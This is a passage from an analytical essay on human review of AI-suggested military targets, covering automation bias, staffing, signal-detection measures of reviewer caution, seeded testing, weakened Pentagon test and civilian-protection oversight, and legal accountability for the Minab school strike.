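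The formula slightly favours delay, because it leaves out the chance that a reviewer might wrongly reject a real target. It also sets no minimum level of certainty, so it could be used to excuse an attack on a vehicle that is probably civilian. A commander should therefore use it only to decide whether to look again at a target that already appears lawful.

Much military delay has nothing to do with checking targets. Planned air strikes follow a 72-hour cycle, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine. One of them saw it frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when known targets became urgent and he still had to wait three or four days to hit them. Matching weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers takes up much of the cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could cut the time spent allocating aircraft from 12–18 hours to a few hours. A force that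 saved ten hours there could give every target another hour of review and still strike sooner than it does now.

### Hours and people

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a targeting officer could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves about 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Forty-five seconds may be enough to look at a picture and describe it, but not to find an independent source or study a site at several times of day.

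A short final approval can be part of a careful review, because other people may have spent weeks on the target beforehand, especially if it is a fixed site that a force strikes on the first day of a war. How careful the review is depends on how much work all the reviewers have done and how recently they did it.

If two people each spend 30 minutes on every target in a list of 1,000, the review takes 1,000 hours of work. Finishing in one day would take about 42 people working without a break, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. If one target in ten is difficult and needs another eight hours of work, the total rises to 1,800 hours, or 225 shifts, which twelve people could complete in about four working weeks.

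A large armed force can manage these numbers. The best-regarded targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war had more than 2,000 staff, though they also did many other jobs. In a planned campaign, a shortage of reviewers therefore results largely from how commanders assign people and when they start the work.

An early review goes out of date, however. In the 72-hour cycle, planners lock the target list 36 hours before a day of air missions begins. An aircraft may strike at any time during that day, so a strike can come 36 to 60 hours after the list closes. Someone should review each target again shortly before the attack. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or 11 shifts.

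Shortening the cycle would reduce this gap, but it could also leave less time for review. The stage in which staff develop and rank targets now lasts about 24 hours. Reviewing 300 targets in that time, at an hour each, would require 13 people working at once. If planners cut the stage to eight hours, the same review would require 38. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders impressed by fast software may underestimate the people and time that difficult judgements require. They add that a force that has cut its staff too far will also cope badly if the software fails.

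### What the organisation has to supply

An analyst cannot make up for a badly run headquarters by concentrating harder. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) argues that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them, since some organisations waste advanced technology and others compensate for its weaknesses. GC REAIM says developers and commanders should deal with risks early, because the people who use a system may have little power to correct its basic flaws.

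Training should be specific to the job. CSET recommends that people involved in lethal operations pass examinations for their role, and that their units renew their certification regularly. For an image analyst, a good examination would cover local objects that look like targets, such as cranes and water tankers, and the weather in which the detector fails. GC REAIM also recommends training to recognise automation bias and to prevent the loss of skills. Analysts could, for example, spend part of each month searching images without the software.

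The display should help analysts doubt a label when they have reason to. The picture's age, the light and weather when it was taken, and the detector's error rate in similar terrain would be more useful for this than a confidence score, which is not enough on its own. GC REAIM describes another technique, in which a system flags moral choices that have no clearly better option and leaves them to a person. This could draw a commander's attention to a difficult strike, but only if the software detected the difficulty.

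People also need authority to stop the software, because rejecting false detections one at a time is a poor remedy if a detector starts mistaking every crane for a launcher. Probasco found that operators in the 18th Airborne Corps disabled algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. On another occasion, soldiers saw that changing weather was making an algorithm less accurate and worked with its developers to improve it.

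The corps could respond like this because it developed, tested and revised the software in 90-day cycles tied to regular exercises. A separate company, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests, and the managers sometimes gave the same task to several suppliers and compared the results. Engineers from the suppliers worked beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and collected complaints. Soldiers could therefore report a fault to someone nearby who could fix it, then try the new version in an exercise.

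Most units will not have a team of engineers on site. CSET proposes that each unit appoint a responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer, who would record mistakes by the software and its users and report them to a higher authority. This officer should be able to report outside the targeting team, since its leaders may not welcome evidence that their software has become unreliable.

### How well these measures work

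There is little direct evidence that any of these measures makes reviewers better at catching false targets. Probasco relied on interviews and on watching an exercise in June 2023. Her account shows that soldiers noticed some faults and acted on them, but not how many they missed. The small size of the corps' targeting cell is evidence that it was efficient, but not that it rejected more of the wrong targets.

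Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that well-designed displays, training and certification could at least partly address automation bias, but they do not report testing these measures in a targeting team. The experiments with volunteers offer some support for training, since people who knew more about AI were more selective about its advice. Explanations made Israeli personnel more willing to follow a targeting system, but this does not show that explanations helped them catch its mistakes.

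The eight steps are still worth taking, because most take little effort and several address errors that investigators have found in real strikes. The blind first look has the weakest support, because nobody appears to have tested it with targeting staff who can replay the video and consult other sensors. A force could try the blind first look on planned targets, where an extra minute does little harm, before using it on targets that may escape.

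Software that rechecks the intelligence behind a target can compare dates, search public records and look for new walls far faster than a person can. Until someone publishes how many errors Central Command's new tools miss, their results should add to an analyst's checks, not replace them. The screen would show which checks still need doing if it listed what the software compared, with the date of each item, whereas a green tick could encourage the analyst to move on.

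## How caution can be measured

A commander can't tell how careful the staff are from the targeting software's accuracy or from whether a person has to approve each target, though both are easy to find out. The software is equally accurate whether or not the analyst looks at the picture. An approval button lets analysts refuse a target, but they can also approve every target without checking any of them.

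Tests should measure the analyst and the software together, at the speed of a real operation. An analyst with five minutes and an infrared image may catch nearly every false launcher, but miss many at the reported pace of 80 approvals an hour. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, warns that technical measures of AI systems in general may not match their performance in operations.

### Separating skill from leniency

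Testers need two rates: the share of correct suggestions that a reviewer accepts and the share of wrong ones. In the launcher example, the careful analyst accepted 95 and 5 per cent, and the trusting analyst 99 and 60 per cent. The trusting analyst may be worse at telling launchers from cranes, or simply readier to say yes. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the two explanations. It calls accepting a real target a hit and accepting a wrong one a false alarm, and combines the two rates in two ways:

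d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, 1.645 for 95 per cent and −1.645 for 5 per cent. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer distinguishes real targets from wrong ones, and is 0 if the reviewer cannot tell them apart. Bias, c, is negative if the reviewer leans towards approval and positive if towards rejection.

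| Reviewer | Launchers accepted | Other objects accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| Trusting | 99% | 60% | about 2.07 | about −1.29 |
| Rejects half at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The trusting analyst is less able to tell the objects apart and is also strongly inclined to approve. Better images or a second sensor might raise d′, and different instructions or incentives might change c. If only c changed, so that the analyst had no bias but the same d′ of 2.07, the analyst would accept about 85 per cent of the launchers and 15 per cent of the other objects. Precision after review would rise from 13 to about 34 per cent.

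When most suggestions are wrong and the two kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer should lean towards rejection rather than aim for a bias of 0. The best bias, c, is ln(W × L) ÷ d′, where W is the number of wrong suggestions for each right one, and L is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong one than to reject a right one. The launcher queue has about 11 wrong boxes for each right one. If L is 1, the careful analyst's best c is about 0.73, which means accepting 82 per cent of the launchers and 0.9 per cent of the other objects. Precision would then be about 89 per cent instead of 63. If L is 10, the analyst would accept only about one wrong object but would reject about 37 of the 90 launchers. Choosing L is a decision for commanders and lawyers, not for the testers.

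These formulas assume that the evidence for real and wrong targets follows two bell curves of equal width, which may be only roughly true. They also can't be used with rates of 0 or 100 per cent, where z is infinite, so testers usually add half a case to each count. A single d′ for deserts and cities could hide a reviewer's poor performance in cities.

### Why review times and override rates mislead

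Review times are easy to collect, and very short ones are a useful warning because nobody can consult a second sensor in two seconds. A long review is much weaker evidence of care, since the analyst may have been waiting for a slow server. If a commander set a minimum of 60 seconds, some analysts would keep the window open that long without checking the target more carefully.

The override rate, the share of suggestions that reviewers reject, depends on the software as much as on the reviewer. The careful analyst rejects about 88 per cent of the 1,089 boxes in the launcher queue. Suppose an update makes the software right 95 per cent of the time. The same analyst, with the same skill, now rejects about 95 of 1,000 new boxes, half of them wrongly. A headquarters that saw only the override rate might conclude that the analyst had become complacent.

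The opposite mistake is also possible, because an analyst who rejected 95 of the 1,000 boxes at random would have the same override rate as the careful analyst but would catch only about 5 of the 50 wrong boxes, instead of 47 or 48.

### Planting known targets

To calculate hits and false alarms, testers need cases to which they already know the answer. Airports need such cases for X-ray screening too, because real bombs are too rare to show much about how well screeners find them. Threat image projection software therefore inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records the result. The planted threats also keep screeners in the habit of finding threats.

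In a seeded test for image analysts, testers would put a crane labelled "launcher" in the queue and record whether the analyst rejected the label. They would also need to include real launchers, because an analyst who rejected every label would catch all the false ones. To measure the label's influence, they could show the same crane to some analysts with the false label and to others with no label, then compare how many in each group called it a launcher. They could also include scenes in which the software had failed to mark a group of civilians.

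A test needs many planted false targets to show that a reviewer rarely accepts them. If the miss rate, m, is the share of false targets that a reviewer accepts, the chance of catching n false targets in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a reviewer with a miss rate of 5 per cent, the chance of catching 59 out of 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. Catching all 59 therefore supports a miss rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. To support a miss rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence, the reviewer has to catch 299 out of 299.

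This is a hard test to pass. The careful analyst in the launcher example, whose miss rate is exactly 5 per cent, would fail it about 19 times out of 20. Even an analyst with a 1 per cent miss rate would fail 45 per cent of the time. A larger test is fairer to good reviewers. Planting 181 false targets and allowing up to four misses gives the same assurance about the 5 per cent limit, and the analyst with a 1 per cent miss rate would pass about 96 per cent of the time.

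Testing one analyst can take weeks. If one suggestion in 100 is a planted false target, an analyst has to review 5,900 suggestions to see 59 false targets, which takes about 74 hours at 80 suggestions an hour. Seeing 299 would take about 374 hours, or 47 eight-hour shifts. A unit could pool its results to get an answer sooner, but the pooled figure would describe the team and could hide a weak member. If ten analysts each saw six false targets, one who misses 20 per cent of false targets on average would still have a 26 per cent chance of catching all six.

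A good score also applies only to the kinds of cases tested. Results from fifty-nine cranes in bright sunlight are little guide to results at dusk, so testers should draw most cases from mistakes the software has made in the region. They should also plant errors outside the imagery. In an exercise, they could add an outdated record that lists a school as a military site to the target list and see whether the analyst, the lawyer or the commander notices. That would test the whole headquarters for the failure that apparently led to the Minab strike.

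### Keeping test targets away from weapons

Seeded tests, which insert fake threats into real images, are riskier for military image analysts than for baggage screeners. An analyst who accepts a planted launcher could set in motion a real strike on whatever is at those coordinates, while a screener who misses a planted gun only lets through a bag with no gun in it. No public Pentagon document appears to require seeded tests of image analysts or explain how to run them safely.

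The safest method is to replay a recorded queue, at its original speed, on a network with no connection to any launcher. But analysts know it is an exercise and may take more care than usual. Adding test targets to the live queue should measure their usual care more accurately, but it needs strict limits. Testers could restrict it to planned targets and to the analyst's first review, and reveal each test as soon as the analyst has answered. They should never use it for dynamic targets, because soldiers could die while an analyst spends seconds on a fake target.

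The software must also keep test targets out of the target folder. It would be safer for the folder to accept only records with proof that they came from a real sensor, which would block damaged records, than to rely on a hidden tag that a copying error could remove. Somebody outside the targeting team should hold the list of planted targets, account for every one at the end of the shift and have the authority to halt targeting if one is missing. Staff should then delete the test records from intelligence databases and developers' training data.

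Analysts may also come to suspect that any odd-looking target is a test and that accepting it will do no harm. The unit has to treat every suggestion as real until the system reveals that it was a test, and testers should stop adding test targets to the live queue if they find that people are guessing which ones are tests.

### Testing before the software goes into use

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however they are procured. If an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, three officials must also verify, before it is fielded, that its displays, training and procedures "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgement. Neither this verification nor the directive's design provision establishes how often officers actually reject incorrect targets.

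The directive also requires the services to collect data after the first operational tests and to retest the software when it changes. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible level. That is reasonable, since the only way to eliminate mistaken attacks is never to attack, but someone still has to decide what level is acceptable.

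Other Pentagon documents cover more than weapons. *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which seems broad enough to include Maven. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, calls for tests of how people and machines work together and of "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. Calibrated trust is very close to what a seeded test measures.

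Methods for measuring caution are less advanced than the aims. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the department's measures of how people work with autonomous systems as "not yet comprehensive or mature". The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says that surveys are often the only way to evaluate usability, workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys are a sensible way to find out whether a screen is tiring to use, but not whether analysts catch false targets, because an analyst who trusts the software too much may honestly report that the work is easy.

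The test office has run short projects on procedures as well as equipment. One develops and tests rules for staff who use language models to summarise documents, so that they save time without losing accuracy. Another took procedures for joint human and machine targeting to a naval exercise called Resolute Hunter, to standardise and speed up the work. An exercise like that would be a good place to plant false targets, since the staff are already working at speed.

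### Whether decision support gets a weapon review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The Protocol binds Britain but not the United States. US policy still requires legal reviews of weapons, and Directive 3000.09 extends that requirement to the purchase or modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems.

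It is unclear whether image software that only suggests targets needs a weapon review. One argument against a review is that the software, like a map or a radio, damages nothing by itself. But a force that finds its targets with a neural network has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, even if its missiles are old. This second argument is stronger where the software largely determines what people look at and how long they have to decide. In the United States, the answer also depends on whether Maven is part of a weapon system, which is unsettled.

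Even a full weapons review might not measure how carefully analysts use a detector. The UK Government (2024) explains in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* that a British review considers whether a weapon can function properly for its purpose and whether international law would prohibit it. A detector could pass on both points and still be dangerous if analysts accept every target it flags. Reviewers would need results from tests of the software and its users together, including the share of false targets that analysts accepted.

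It is also hard to decide when a software update requires a new review. A House of Lords committee asked the government to set thresholds for this. The government answered that a new review would be appropriate if an update materially changed the weapon, and called the process iterative, but gave no number. If developers revise software every 90 days, as the 18th Airborne Corps did, it will change many times in small ways. A usable threshold could be a drop in precision, or a rise in the reviewers' miss rate, beyond a limit set in the first review.

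### Logs, audits and strike results

Once the software is in use, a good log would save the picture as the analyst saw it on screen, including the box, label, score and date, which the original drone video alone would not show. The log would also record which other sources the analyst opened, what the analyst answered and when. If it also recorded whether image software had found the target, the military would not have to say, as it did about Somalia, that there was no way of knowing whether strikes had used AI.

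Auditors can re-examine a random sample of decisions. They should not know the original answer, and where possible they should have later or better evidence. If they examine 300 approved targets and find that 30 were wrong, the true share of wrong approvals is probably between about 7 and 14 per cent. The sample should also include rejected suggestions and pictures in which the software marked nothing. Otherwise the auditors will not find real launchers that analysts rejected or objects that the software missed.

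The British government describes after-action reports and investigations as one layer of its controls, along with testing and training beforehand and monitoring during use. Strike results are the most direct evidence that a target was wrong, but they arrive slowly and are incomplete. A force learns much more about the targets it hits than about those it rejects. Analysts may not be able to tell from rubble what a building was used for, and they may begin their damage assessment with the same label that led to the strike.

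Rare mistakes also take many strikes to measure. If AI-assisted strikes hit the wrong target 2 per cent of the time and other strikes 1 per cent, a force would need to know the outcome of about 2,300 strikes of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. By then the AI-assisted strikes would have hit about 46 wrong targets. A seeded test can reveal a weakness in the review before any strike takes place.

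### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon office best placed to demand such tests is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In the 2025 fiscal year, it rated only 4 of the 11 systems it could assess (36 per cent) as operationally effective, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. It also judged testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations.

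In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). His memo said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, and that staffing had recovered to 45 positions by that September.

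The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO identified this as a risk but confirmed no cases.

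The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as finished tests, cancelled programmes and mergers. The office oversaw only about 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a fast-track procurement route called the middle tier of acquisition, which is more worrying for fast-moving software. GAO asked whether the office needs an explicit requirement to oversee middle-tier and classified programmes.

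The public list for 30 September 2025 has no entry named Maven. It includes the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, an Army ground station that processes sensor data for targeting. Maven might be listed under another name or in a classified entry, and other organisations test it, including the contractor MORSE. Still, the office's criteria include equipment that enables a critical combat capability, and a system that helps choose thousands of targets seems to qualify.

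The Pentagon's work on responsible AI is also understaffed. According to an October GAO report, summarised in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the office in charge of the work had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February, and 29 of 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

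GAO also surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which included tools for identifying targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI guidelines. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But projects should have a monitoring plan before deployment, because a detector's precision can fall sharply when the weather or the base rate changes.

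### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can now check less than they could a year ago. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 the test office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view, and that readers now need a military access card to see them. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The law requires the office to publish the annual reports online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), and two Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation.

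The Pentagon's reason has some force. An enemy that learned that Maven mistakes a certain crane for a launcher at dusk could park cranes where it wanted American missiles to land. This justifies withholding the details of particular failures, but not the fact that a test took place. The Pentagon could publish how many false targets it had planted, the date of the last test and whether reviewers' miss rate was below 1 per cent, between 1 and 5 per cent, or higher. An enemy would gain very little from those figures. There is currently no public miss rate for the people who review Maven's suggestions.

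Britain does not appear to publish such figures either. In 2024 its defence ministry promised to release the minutes of its AI ethics panel. It has also committed to exploring auditable licences and regular recertification for military AI operators "where appropriate", and a seeded test would fit naturally into a licence. The ministry has said it will share suitable information about classified programmes with Parliament through appropriate mechanisms, so a parliamentary committee could ask for the miss rate in private.

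## How the duty is enforced

A commander may retrain staff because of a high miss rate, but that doesn't make anyone accountable for a strike that has already killed people. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the United States has not announced any punishment, charge or payment. Several routes could still lead to one of these, but what must be proved differs greatly between them.

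### Discipline inside the armed forces

Rules of engagement are the simplest rules to enforce because they are orders. A commander can make them stricter than the law of war, for instance by requiring reasonable certainty that a target is military. Disobeying a lawful order is an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, so a prosecutor does not have to prove a war crime. However, the people who issue the rules can withdraw them. If the rules stop requiring a second source to confirm a target, an officer who skips that step has not disobeyed them. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* recalls that Hegseth has scoffed at "stupid rules of engagement".

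After a suspected mistake, a commander usually appoints an officer to investigate. In the Army, that officer establishes what probably happened and may recommend punishment, but the commander can reject the recommendation. The commander can counsel the people involved, reprimand them in writing, remove them from their posts or impose a minor punishment without a trial. A reprimand can end an officer's career. Only a court-martial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

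Dereliction of duty, also under Article 92, is the charge that best fits a careless review. Prosecutors must prove that the accused had a particular duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, whether wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. Neglect means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, neglect that results in death can bring up to 18 months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge.

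The duty can come from a unit's standard operating procedure as well as from a regulation or treaty, so a local rule that analysts must check the date of every picture could support a charge. But a person who fails through ineptitude is not derelict. The manual gives the example of a recruit who tries hard in rifle training and still fails to qualify. An analyst who studies a picture of a crane carefully but honestly mistakes it for a launcher is in much the same position. Ineptitude would not excuse an analyst who never opened the picture, and a good log would record whether it was opened.

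Commanders decide whether to bring a dereliction charge. Since the end of 2023, independent military prosecutors have decided whether to bring murder and manslaughter charges, but those are hard to sustain after a mistaken attack. In April 2002, Major Harry Schmidt, an American pilot, bombed Canadian soldiers on a night exercise near Kandahar, killing four. He had mistaken their gunfire for an attack on his flight. The Air Force first charged him with involuntary manslaughter. In 2004 a general found him guilty of dereliction without a trial, reprimanded him and docked about $5,700 of his pay.

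### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a government building, about 400 metres away, that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list. The coordinates they received led them to an open field, so they picked a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description they were given from the ground. Just before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the hospital was on it.

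US Central Command's investigation, published in April 2016, found that some personnel had broken both the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military took action against 16 people, including a general, with measures ranging from counselling to removal from command, but court-martialled nobody. Gen. Joseph Votel, then head of the command, said the failures did not amount to a war crime because they were unintentional. MSF called the punishments out of proportion to the deaths and asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place.

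No one was punished for the Kabul strike of August 2021. The Air Force's inspector general found mistakes in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law. He left discipline to the chain of command. That December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the advice of two senior generals not to discipline anyone. His spokesman described a breakdown in process, not negligence or misconduct.

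The main difference between the two strikes is that the Kunduz investigators could connect particular people with particular rules they had broken. In Kabul, each person's judgement looked defensible given what the others had reported, and the errors compounded. That is a reason not to punish the officer who approved the strike, but it doesn't settle whether anyone was negligent. The people who designed the process, staffed it and decided how much doubt it had to resolve may have been.

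After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA punished the people who had supplied the wrong location, dismissing one officer and reprimanding six managers. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign on behalf of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible because officials of another agency had misinformed them.

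Minab resembles Kabul and Belgrade in the anonymous officials' account, in which many people handled an old record. But if CNN's sources are right that commanders approved strikes on records flagged as out of date, Minab is closer to Kunduz, because investigators could connect a known warning with the person who overrode it.

### When a mistake becomes a war crime

Under Additional Protocol I, "wilfully" attacking civilians is a grave breach, the most serious class of war crime. According to the Red Cross commentary, "wilfully" covers recklessness (knowing of a serious risk and accepting it) but not ordinary negligence. The table shows how this applies to an officer who approves a strike on a school.

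| State of mind | What the officer does | Likely criminal result | Is the state responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Knows it is a school and attacks it | War crime | Yes |
| Recklessness | Sees a warning, realises the building may be civilian and approves anyway | War crime under customary law | Yes |
| Negligence | Skips a required check without thinking about the risk | Possibly dereliction, but usually no war crime | Yes, if the check was feasible |
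| Reasonable mistake | Makes every feasible check and is still wrong | None | Usually not |

Over-reliance on software normally counts as negligence at most. An officer who assumes that Maven would have flagged a bad record does not think there is a serious risk, so automation bias can work as a defence against a claim of recklessness, which becomes harder to prove as trust in the software increases.

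If a commander clicks past a warning that a record is out of date, the log is evidence that the commander knew of the risk. A test report showing that the unit's analysts accept half of all false targets is also evidence of this, if the commander has read it. The flagging tools that Central Command has added since Minab could help a prosecutor, but they would also give a better defence to an officer whose screen showed no flag.

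Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. Under Article 86 of the Protocol, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and they did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) extends this to military commanders who should have known. Both rules require a crime by a subordinate. An analyst who makes an honest mistake has not committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. In either case, the prosecutor has to prove that the commander was personally reckless or acted with intent.

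Few courts could try an American for a mistaken strike in Iran. Courts-martial have jurisdiction over US service members anywhere in the world. Federal courts can hear some cases under the War Crimes Act of 1996, but prosecutors did not use it until 2023, when they charged four soldiers linked to Russia. In both systems, the government whose forces carried out the strike decides whether to prosecute.

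The ICC currently has no jurisdiction over Minab, because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but this would expose Iranian officials to it too. The United States would veto a referral by the UN Security Council. The court's statute also generally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have interpreted this as excluding recklessness alone. Other countries may prosecute grave breaches in their own courts, but they would first have to get custody of a suspect.

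### The UN finding on Minab

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covers the strike on the school in Minab and a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd, which Central Command denies carrying out. The mission consists of independent experts and reports to the UN Human Rights Council. According to WYSO's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact" and was not hit by a stray missile or in an attack on the base next door.

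The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission also considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target worse than negligence, because the United States had attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". According to the mission, US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it adequately. The American officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an old database entry and did not mention such intelligence. Both accounts could be true, but an attack on a person requires somebody to check that the person is there.

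To convict anyone, a prosecutor would have to show that a particular person was reckless. The analyst who noticed the new walls in 2019 knew the record was wrong but did not attack anything. The commander who approved the list had the authority to stop the strike but may never have heard of the analyst's note. A court can't combine one person's knowledge with another's authority to find either of them reckless. CNN's report of ignored alerts matters because, if accurate, it means the same people had both the knowledge and the authority. A conviction also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than "reasonable grounds to believe".

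The finding isn't binding, though courts could later use the evidence behind it. The White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department gave the findings no credibility and said the administration had withdrawn from the council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission also found that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity against its own people, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

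Neither American reply, as the news agencies quoted it, disputed the evidence about the building. Shalev (2026) adds in a commentator's newsletter, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no response. In June President Trump had said that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. That may well be true, but an attack can be reckless without being deliberate. In March Human Rights Watch had already called on the United States to investigate the attack as a war crime (*Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end*, 2026).

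### What the state owes

A state can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if no individual is guilty. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has joined, makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do. The divisions between offices that would obstruct a prosecution do not affect the state's responsibility, because the analyst, the owner of the database and Central Command all acted for the United States.

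The families' strongest argument is that the United States did not do everything feasible to verify the target. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), by the legal scholar Natali Gbele, cites Milanovic's point that journalists identified the school from open sources alone. The US military probably could have done the same. The defence would be that planners had to check a thousand targets at once, while the journalists knew which building to look at. This defence is weaker because the United States chose the day the war began, so planners had time to prepare.

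A responsible state owes full reparation, but almost no court can order it for the families. The United States does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and in 2019 it ended a treaty with Iran that had given the court jurisdiction over some disputes. American judges are also reluctant to review targeting. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles had destroyed in 1998.

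Governments have obtained more compensation by negotiating. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, without accepting liability. After bombing China's embassy in Belgrade, it paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. The US military's condolence payments for the Kunduz hospital strike were about $6,000 for each person killed, while the airliner settlement was about $249,000 per victim, roughly 40 times as much. The difference has more to do with whether a government pursued the claim than with how careless the attackers were.

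Families from Minab are suing in Iran for damages from the United States. The first hearing took place in Tehran on 24 November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). International law generally protects a state from foreign courts over the acts of its armed forces, so even if the families win, they may be unable to collect the money abroad. One father told the news agency EFE that he wanted to know how a country with the best satellites had attacked the school, and why. The Pentagon could answer part of his question by publishing its investigation.

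### Prevention and oversight

The Pentagon adopted a plan in August 2022 to prevent civilian harm and respond to it better, partly because of the Kabul strike. Under the plan, specialists would work inside targeting teams, with support from a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence that Congress required by law. These specialists have a clear advantage over the other reviewers because their only job is to look for civilians.

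The programme never reached full strength. Salon's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026), an article by ProPublica, reports that the department began to scrap it in the spring of 2025 as inconsistent with Hegseth's doctrine of "lethality". Current and former staff said it had lost about 90 per cent of its capacity by the time of the Minab strike. The Pentagon's inspector general later described civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive". Staff also said it is impossible to know whether a stronger programme would have made a difference.

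In July, ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that the cuts might violate federal law. They asked 20 questions, including why the department had not cooperated with the inspector general. An inspector general can demand records and publish criticism but cannot restore a budget or discipline a commander. The Pentagon said only that it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

Reporting duties are better at informing the department than the public. Pentagon policy requires personnel to report possible violations of the law of war up the chain of command, and contractors have similar duties under their contracts. But these duties do not require superiors to tell the public. Hindustan Times reported that some personnel knew within hours of the Minab strike that the United States was responsible. That March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school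 as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon has still not answered publicly.

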